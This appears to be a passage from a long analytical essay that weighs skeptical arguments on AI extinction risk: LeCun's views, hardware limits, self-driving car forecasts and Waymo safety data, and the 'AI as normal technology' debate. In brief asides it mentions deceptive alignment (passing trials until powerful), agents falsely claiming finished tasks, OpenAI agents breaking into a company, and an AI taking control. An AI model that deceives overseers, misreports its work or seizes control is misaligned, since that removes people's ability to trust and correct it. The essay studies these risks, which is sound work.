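At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, LeCun said again that language models aren't a viable path to humanlike intelligence. He also said that AI smarter than humans will probably emerge eventually, though not within three years, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence…* (2026). On that view, the limits of language models can justify a low estimate of extinction risk for the next few years but not for the century. LeCun's company is trying to overcome those limits, and Alliancy remarks that the world models he wants to build seem to be the ones to worry about. If JEPA works as he hopes, he will need another reason to put the risk below 0.01%.

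At an event in Seoul in October, LeCun said that today's AI merely replays knowledge that humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception fits the evidence, since programs can check answers most easily in those fields. But it matters a lot to anybody worried about dangerous AI, because hacking is software work and AI research consists largely of mathematics and programming. LeCun's claim about planning is also harder to defend for software than for the physical world. An agent that completes half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours must be doing something that serves the purpose of planning, whether or not it meets his definition.

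### The AAAI survey

Many researchers shared LeCun's doubts in early 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) said scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey accompanied a study by 24 experienced researchers, including Brooks and Dietterich. The study found that existing systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past episodes.

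AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. The 76% probably describes only some of the 475, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body.

The question's wording also leaves room for interpretation. It covers all current approaches, not only language models, but is limited to the effect of scaling them up. Reasoning models were still new, and a respondent could have counted reinforcement learning on checked answers as either scaling or a new approach. A respondent could also doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect AGI to arrive.

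Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules to symbols, as a logic program does. Progress on FrontierMath suggests that this estimate was too high, although a model may well use symbolic tools such as algebra software when solving problems.

### Dettmers and the cost of moving data

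Dettmers, who trained the coding agent on imaginary bugs, makes one of the most detailed hardware arguments against AGI. He became known for methods that store a model's parameters in fewer bits, so he has spent years working with the limits of chips. His post *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) starts from the fact that a chip has to move numbers to where it computes with them.

Smaller transistors have made computing very fast, but moving data over a distance still takes time. Processors keep a small, fast memory beside the computing units and larger memories further away, which use the same technology but are slower because the data has further to travel. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that engineers could easily build a chip capable of 10¹⁹ operations per second, but they couldn't supply it with data fast enough to use that speed.

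In his view, GPU performance per dollar stopped improving around 2018, and manufacturers have relied since then on one-time improvements. For example, they moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones so that a chip could handle more numbers at a time. He thinks this approach is exhausted, and that any further change will either save memory but make computing less efficient, or do the reverse. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack may help until 2026 or 2027.

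Dettmers believes that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, so it matters whether chips keep improving. Suppose each step forward needs ten times as much computation as the last. If the price of computation falls tenfold between steps, every step costs the same. If the price stays the same and the first step costs $1 billion, the next three cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion, and soon nobody can pay for another. In December 2025, Dettmers expected "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

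His deadline is the end of 2027, so it's too early to say whether he was right. He called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive. Models made large gains in 2026, but we can't tell from their test scores alone how much came from scale and how much from better training.

A limit on chips also wouldn't necessarily limit what AI can do. Dettmers observes that small companies have reached frontier performance with few resources, and that they might build the best model of all if they "innovate beyond scale". He doubts that anyone can improve much on the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which he considers "close to physically optimal". But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on a tiny fraction of a data center's power. He argues that human brains have reached a limit too, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest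 enough food to support a bigger brain for both herself and her baby, but machines don't have that problem. The brain may be a poor guide to what silicon chips can do, but it's a good reason to doubt that current designs are near the limit for intelligence in general.

The claim in Dettmers's title, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, also depends on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. A system that outperformed people at every desk job wouldn't qualify. He still considers AI a useful tool. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and said that AI had written over 95% of the piece from his spoken notes.

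### Robots

The claims about limits hold up best for robots, and success on math problems doesn't weaken them there. Dettmers expects robots to need ever more data, as language models do, and considers data from the physical world too expensive to collect. There is no collection of robot data comparable to the text on the internet. A robot also has to practice in real time and may break things while it learns. Simulation would avoid much of this delay and damage, but AAAI lists whether simulators can be made realistic enough as an open question. In its chapter on embodied AI, AAAI also argues that a system can't learn how to act just by watching video, which suggests that LeCun's approach will need practice as well as video.

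Without capable robots, an AI system would depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, so killing everyone would eventually shut it down too. This dependence is a good reason to expect that a system that values its own survival would not wipe out humanity while robots remain poor. It offers less protection against people who use AI to make weapons, and none against an AI system that takes control and keeps people working. It would also end if robots became capable enough, and the AAAI chapter found "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots that match or exceed human performance.

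## Self-driving cars as a lesson about forecasts

Self-driving cars arrived years later than their developers had promised. Practitioners who doubt forecasts of very powerful AI probably cite this history more than any other. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, says many of his intuitions about AI come from those years. Skeptical practitioners argue that impressive AI systems take far longer to become dependable than outsiders expect, so AI able to overpower humanity must be a long way off too.

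### Promises of the 2010s

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, told a TED audience that his oldest son was 11 and could get a driver's license in four and a half years. He said his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. By late 2019 the project had become a separate company, Waymo, which served some suburbs of Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver behind the wheel.

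Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in high-volume use for ride-hailing in 2021. It had no such car in service that year, and in 2022 it gave up on Argo AI, the developer it had backed. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch that summer. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. It had none that year. When Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025, it had 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

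Brooks, the roboticist, keeps a list of 20 such predictions, which he describes as a snapshot of what major executives were saying in 2017. Eighteen had come due by January 2026, and he counts none as fulfilled, even late. He compiled the list to show how strong the hype was, so it isn't a fair sample of what people in the industry expected. Executives also had investors to impress, but Urmson was an engineer who knew his system better than almost anyone.

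### Why a good demonstration proves so little

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's estimate that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A car that crashed once every 1,000 miles would be far too dangerous to use, yet it would complete a ten-mile demonstration without crashing 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that its car has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do, a developer needs about 800,000 miles without one.

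Most of those miles are easy. The difficulty is the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of the failures. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It will then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, which is about 26 times as often as a human driver has an injury crash. After 10 million miles of testing, the developer will have seen only about 63% of the kinds, and fixing any one of them removes just a thousandth of the problem. The car therefore has to cope with situations that nobody trained it for, which is a case of distribution shift.

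Brooks encountered one of these situations on his street in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck had stopped outside his house with a nine-foot load hanging past its side, and an empty Waymo car tried three times to squeeze by. Each time, Brooks walked at it until it backed off. He writes that a human driver would have understood what was happening and turned around. The car eventually turned around, and he infers that a remote employee had told it to.

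Rare situations can also affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got past more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, waiting cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended its service. A developer who expected only occasional, independent requests would have planned for far fewer staff than the power cut required.

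### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the progression from a demonstration to a product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. In his experience, each nine takes about as much work as the last. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a Waymo car had given him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, which made him think the product was very close. During his five years at Tesla, the team later got through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more still to go. He now finds demonstrations of any kind "extremely" unimpressive.

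The long tail helps explain why the work doesn't get easier. Each additional nine of reliability removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. Those that are left are rarer and more varied, so engineers need more driving to find them and learn less from each.

Two or three nines in five years is one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, a system would need about seven to ten years to get from 90% to 99.999%. The improvement is exponential, because the failure rate falls tenfold at regular intervals, though it feels slow to the people doing the work. At Tesla's pace, the length of feasible tasks would double every six to nine months, according to the formula for compounding errors, which assumes that steps fail independently. METR's early data on AI agents gave a doubling time of about seven months.

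The match could easily be a coincidence, since Karpathy was giving a rough count from memory and cars have little in common with software agents. Still, the match means that his experience is compatible with the rapid growth in time horizons. Believing in the march of nines is a reason to expect useful autonomy later than a demonstration suggests, but not to expect progress to stop.

Karpathy limits his claim to work in which mistakes can do serious harm. This includes serious software engineering, where one error can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, but not programming for fun. Patel objected that developers spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which they now get from general models. Putting AI to work in a new field might then be more like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much developers really get for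 free, because language models still have many gaps. Patel also mentioned that a car has to react at once, which limits the size of its model, while a system in a data center can take more time and use more computing power.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, when many executives were still promising driverless cars within a few years, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, AI and spaceflight. He promised to review it every year until 2050. For most items he gave a year before which the event would not happen, and for some he added a year by which it would. In January 2026 he wrote that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". A selection shows how they stood by the autumn:

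| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo, by far the largest service, operates in 15 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in the service area | Not before 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by January 2025, with remote help |
| A major city reserves a large area for driverless cars | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | Brooks knows of no city that has given it any thought |
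| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Below 8.5% in 2025 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, from 2023 |

Brooks's clearest success is having expected a slow rollout when the industry promised a fast one. His overall score is less impressive than it looks, because a "not before" prediction can't fail if the event never happens. He counts his date for electric cars as a hit, even though he calls it "probably wildly optimistic." He also counts language models as the next big thing, although they too are deep learning systems and he admits he had no idea it would be them.

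He made one serious error in the pessimistic direction. By his own account, Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. He classifies it as "hemming and hawing", a category he added in 2025, because the companies had promised cars that drive themselves and Waymo's cars get help from people. That difference is real, but he introduced the category after the event. In his prediction about the 50 cities, however, he accepts services with remote help, which makes that prediction easier to refute.

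Brooks already counts that prediction as correct. In the summer of 2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027 alone. But Waymo grew from five cities to 15 in the first nine months of 2026, so it would now need to grow a little more than threefold by the end of 2027 to reach fifty. He will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

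### What Waymo's cars do now

Waymo's weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, as Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026) reports. California alone had about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September, a state record, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Nearly half the miles the cars now drive there are driven without a passenger. Waymo's fleet of more than 4,000 cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, and it adds about 50 million miles a quarter. Americans drive over three trillion miles a year, so Waymo still accounts for about one mile in 15,000.

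Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 the company estimates for human drivers. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent. The difference was largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

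The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human rate. Waymo starts from police reports in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the number of injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, people never report 32% of them to the police. Even without this correction, which lowers the human rate to about 2.6 per million miles, Waymo's rate is still 74% lower.

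Researchers at Waymo published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Waymo's summary. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, published a more independent check. It studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The driverless cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, however, they crashed 4% more often than human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026).

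Critics also object to comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with all other traffic, including old cars and distracted drivers. They say the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The same article reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, thinks such totals understate odd failures and traffic jams. Waymo's cars have also had little practice in snow, and they haven't driven enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. Still, there is now strong evidence that they injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate.

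Brooks counts three groups of people who help self-driving cars operate. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff give a car instructions when it gets stuck, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door left open. The remote staff don't steer, but they might tell a car to ignore a dark traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Waymo doesn't publish how often remote staff intervene, and Brooks's figure of "every few miles" is hearsay. Karpathy similarly told Patel that the companies may have moved the driver to where passengers can't see him, but added that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

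An engineer would have been right to say in 2018 that driverless taxis would take until the mid-2020s and need a lot of human help, but wrong to think that rare driving situations would keep them off the streets permanently.

### Christiano's bets

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano lost money by expecting self-driving cars too soon. In *Self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) recalls betting at even odds in early 2016 that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he met disagreed, so he made about a dozen such bets. When they came due, only Phoenix clearly qualified.

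After 10 to 20 hours of reading, Christiano had given a 60% probability to self-driving cars in ten cities. Three people he talked to who worked on self-driving cars thought even 50% seemed crazy. Their judgment was better than his, which is some of the best evidence in this history that practitioners' experience helps with forecasts. It also weakens the impression that everybody in the field was wildly optimistic, which he thinks comes from company valuations, vague headlines and Musk.

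In hindsight he would have said 30–40%. He considers 10% about as unreasonable as 60%, because by 2023 the technology and the rules were ready enough that the exact date depended on chance events such as the pandemic. One lost bet can't settle whether he is right, since an event with a 35% probability usually doesn't happen.

In the comments under the post, a reader asked Christiano whether he would take the same bet for July 2028. He said yes, and gave a median of two and a half years until the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities, which meant about January 2026. Waymo was selling rides in ten cities by March 2026, though one of them, Orlando, isn't among the 50 largest. In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo opens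 new cities gradually, so the exact date the forecast came true depends on when a service counts as public. But his second forecast was only months off, and anyone who had taken the other side of the 2028 bet would now be losing.

His first forecast was off by a little under three years, since something he had expected within seven and a half years took about ten. That delay is long for an investor but small for a forecast that covers a century.

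Christiano thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from self-driving cars that the need for reliability will delay AI everywhere. Driving is unusual even among human jobs because most of it is easy and the main task is to avoid mistakes in the rare difficult moments. A software engineer can run tests and reconsider before releasing anything. Karpathy would reply that serious software often has no room for mistakes either. They disagree partly about who does the checking. An AI system can be useful with far fewer nines of reliability where a program or a person can catch its errors before they do damage.

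He also noticed that expert opinion differs between the two cases. The people who built self-driving cars thought a 30% chance of success by July 2023 was too high. In 2023 he gave the same 30% chance to "transformative AI" by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. The AI researchers he respected most thought that was too low. He chose those researchers himself, and LeCun would disagree with them. But someone who trusts builders' forecasts because they were right about cars can't dismiss the builders who expect powerful AI soon.

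### From late cars to a low estimate

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects AI able to overpower humanity in 2035. If forecasts of this kind are too short by a factor of three, a much larger error than Christiano's, that AI would take 27 years to arrive instead of nine. It would arrive in 2053, still well before 2100.

Such a delay has little effect on an estimate for the century in a simple model. Suppose this kind of AI has the same chance of arriving each year, with even odds that it arrives within nine years. It then has a 99.7% chance of arriving before 2100. If the even-odds date moves to 27 years from now, the chance is still 85%. Someone who thinks such AI would carry a 10% risk of extinction would lower their overall estimate from about 10% to 8.5%. To get below 1%, the even-odds date would have to be almost 500 years away. The delay might also lower the 10% itself if safety researchers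 made good use of the extra 18 years, but the history of self-driving cars offers little evidence about that.

Technologies that miss their predicted dates sometimes never arrive. Brooks's list also includes the hyperloop, a scheme for moving people between cities at very high speed through tubes, whose last developers went out of business. In 2020, after ten years of missed promises about self-driving cars, a forecaster could reasonably have raised the probability of some hidden obstacle. As of 2026, we know there wasn't one in cities like Phoenix. Self-driving cars are therefore an odd choice of evidence that powerful AI will never come, because the skeptics were right about the date but the technology still arrived.

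Self-driving cars are also a single case, chosen after people knew how it had turned out. The same scorecard includes a counterexample, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times in the eight years before Brooks made his predictions. Eight years later the count was 582, growth that he "certainly did not foresee". The jump in FrontierMath scores is another counterexample. Christiano says his own predictions about AI have missed in both directions about equally often. To estimate how late technologies usually are, a forecaster needs a list of cases chosen before their outcomes were known.

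The march of nines also applies to safeguards. If each nine of reliability takes years of work and contact with real conditions, then making a powerful AI system obey instructions in every situation should too. Practitioners who use the march of nines to argue that dangerous AI is far off can't also assume that dependable controls will come quickly once it's here.

Self-driving cars had to be reliable before anyone would let them carry passengers. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, General Motors suspended the service and closed the whole business a year later. Passengers, city officials and owners can all refuse a product that isn't good enough. Harmful uses of AI, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, don't need anyone's approval.

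## Slow adoption as a brake on catastrophe

Safety concerns kept self-driving cars off most streets long after the cars could drive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who lead a team that tests AI agents, expect similar caution to slow AI's adoption across the economy. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society over decades. They think people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough.

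Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require models to stop improving. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so longer time horizons don't refute it. They give no probability of catastrophe and consider such figures too unreliable to guide policy. But a reader could still reach a low estimate from their account, because it implies that a dangerous AI system would encounter many cautious people before it could do much harm.

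### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of its use through society, which may require new habits, organizations and laws. A breakthrough in methods doesn't automatically speed up the later stages.

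Product development slows down when mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, which was possible because losing a practice game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. But that took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely expand their road tests quickly. In other industries, much of the knowledge an AI product needs isn't written down, so developers may have to learn it separately in each sector or even each firm.

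Even a finished product can take decades to bring large benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing the economic historian Paul David, write that electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing factories, and the large gains came after they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

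AI has reached people much faster than electricity did, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that counting users exaggerates its spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

### Where mistakes cost most

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for decisions with serious consequences. *Against Predictive Optimization*, an earlier paper they wrote with others, lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of abuse. Most of these systems relied on decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and none of the systems used transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, since it's harder to predict how a complex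 model will behave outside its tests.

Their example of what can go wrong is a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in tests it could "predict" cases that doctors had already recognized.

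This example also weakens their case somewhat, because hospitals were using the tool on patients despite its flaws. And caution may not be the main reason old methods persist. If a complex model predicts crime hardly better than a simple one, a court has no reason to switch, however safe the complex model is. In that case, the 50 applications are a poor guide to how fast organizations would adopt AI that greatly outperformed their existing methods.

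### Time to find and repair failures

Organizations usually try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction too literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system with this flaw would never get control of anything important.

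A slow rollout also limits the damage while engineers fix a problem. Suppose a flaw causes an accident once in 100,000 uses, and engineers need 30 days to repair it after the first accident. During those 30 days, a system used 1,000 times a day would cause 0.3 further accidents on average, while one used ten million times a day would cause 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the flaw shows up early and that each accident does limited damage. A system could pass every early trial by behaving well until it had enough power to do otherwise, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. If they are wrong, cautious adoption could give people a false sense of security.

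### How far AI has spread

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of American firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% had between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms' plans implied 22% within six months. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that the share had reached 22% by the end of July. If it kept rising at that rate, half of American firms would use AI by late 2030, though adoption rarely rises at a constant rate.

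The apparent doubling in the share of firms using AI between June and the end of 2025 combines real growth with a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts the share at around 9% in June, when the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the bureau broadened the question in November to cover AI used in any business function.

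Other surveys give much higher figures because they count workers rather than firms. TechInformed reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that had adopted AI. Weighting firms by their number of employees also raises the Census figure, from 18% to 32%, because large firms adopt AI sooner.

Few firms use AI intensively. In the Census data, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. Tran adds that about half of AI-using firms in a February survey didn't appear to use it for any of the tasks listed, and that only 2% of employers had cut jobs because of it. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of 2,473 small-business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training program used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their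 operations. Those owners aren't representative of small businesses in general.

### Why more use has had little effect

AI has barely affected earnings so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that the share of large organizations scaling up AI agents had risen from 27% to 40% in a year, while at organizations with less than $1 billion in revenue it stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who said AI had any effect on their organization's earnings before interest and taxes also stayed the same, at 37%, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. These answers are self-reported, and the sample leans heavily towards AI users. But executives gave similar answers in another survey, which covered about 6,000 firms in four countries. In that survey, 69% used AI and 89% reported no effect on productivity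 from 2023 to 2025 (@IT, *AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026).

Software developers leave records at every stage of their work, so researchers can see where the gains disappear. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that suggest the next few words of code to agents that complete whole tasks alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

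| Stage of work | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues think human work, such as reviewing the code, slows the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other.

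A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how strong this limit can be. If c is the amount of code, h is human effort, and both start at 1, output is

(½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If c rises to 2.8 and h stays at 1, output grows by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the new apps are poor or users need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

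The study doesn't cover software that firms build for their own use. That may matter, because 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organization had decided against buying a software product or feature that it could build with coding agents. Even so, the study is good evidence that a huge gain on one task can shrink to a modest one by the end of a production process.

The same result also suggests that adoption could speed up if AI systems became reliable enough to review code without people, since human review is part of what slows it down.

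### The AI Futures Project's reply

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people.

The group argues that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful ones. A doctor can open ChatGPT without waiting the months a hospital spends deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Language models spread this way because they are general, so people can use them for many tasks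 without installing a separate system for each or telling their employer.

These figures count everyone who uses AI at all, a kind of measure that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are also a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one short session. That seems right when AI only gives advice. But a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still decides on the treatment, so widespread use of AI as an adviser is only weak evidence that organizations will soon let it act alone.

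The group's example of reckless deployment is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After an untested update, it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and millions of people continued using it once it was back. People noticed the failure quickly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the update reached all those users at once, without any of them deciding to adopt a new system. Firms that subscribe to an AI service are in the same position when the developer replaces the model, and their good experience with the old model may not apply to the new one.

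The AI Futures Project also disputes the supposed limits on how fast products can be developed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group thinks self-driving cars took two decades because AI systems learn much less from each example than people do, and that developers could improve this. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles objected in a comment on the post that learners seem to get difficult movements right without any examples. People may be reusing skills that evolution took millions of years to produce. If so, the comparison with human learners makes the problem look too easy.

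The group suggests that a more efficient system could learn about society from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations instead of slow experiments. This answers only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. A system might well learn how to persuade people from conversations, but it can't learn the long-term effects of a drug that nobody has taken that way.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with them mainly about AI that speeds up AI research. Both sides expect AI's role in that research to grow continuously, but the group thinks this growth could still be extremely fast.

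### What both sides accept

In July 2025, members of the two camps spent two days at a workshop looking for firm disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody develops "strong AGI". By this they mean systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect AI to spread fairly gradually, as each industry becomes convinced it's reliable enough.

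They also agree that AI can score highly on tests and still fail at simple tasks. They thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't book one to London by mistake, whereas an AI agent might get lost on the page, book nothing and then claim to have finished.

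In 2029, AI may still make too many rare errors for uses that demand very high reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor, like *AI 2027*, consider this possible but do not predict it. *AI 2027* expects developers to fix these flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

The agreement covers only the period before strong AGI. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, while his coauthors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think developers can build it in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from the real world, which would slow its progress. But they accept that if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

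This greatly limits how much slow adoption can support a low estimate of extinction risk this century. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary AI products to cause local, repairable harm, and even *AI 2027* largely accepts that. But it doesn't show that strong AGI can emerge only through decades of gradual use. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what follows the period they describe. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might turn out to be zero, which is a much weaker claim than that it's below 1%.

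### Harm that doesn't depend on customers

A developer has to run a new model before selling it, so its own staff can use the model immediately, and they know best how to use it. The AI Futures Project therefore expects AI companies to be among the most important adopters, alongside governments and armed forces. The agents that broke into another company in the summer of 2026 were working inside OpenAI, so customers' reluctance to adopt AI could not have stopped them.

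Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. That claim is hard to defend if a system can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. They also joined their opponents in warning that rapid, secret gains in AI capabilities could be catastrophic, and in urging governments to watch for them. Such gains could occur without any outside customers.

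Military use is another large gap in the argument. "AI as Normal Technology" explicitly excludes it because it involves classified systems and dynamics of its own. The AI Futures Project points out that the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. An armed force that fears falling behind a rival may accept risks that a hospital wouldn't.

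Criminals and terrorists don't have to wait for wider adoption either. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on defenses outside the model, such as email filters against phishing and checks on people who order materials for biological weapons. They also expect AI to help defenders, who can search their own systems for weaknesses and fix them first. But defenders get that benefit only if they adopt the technology. Slow adoption can therefore make computer security worse, because an attacker can start using a new model the day it becomes available, while a hospital or water company may need years to approve it.

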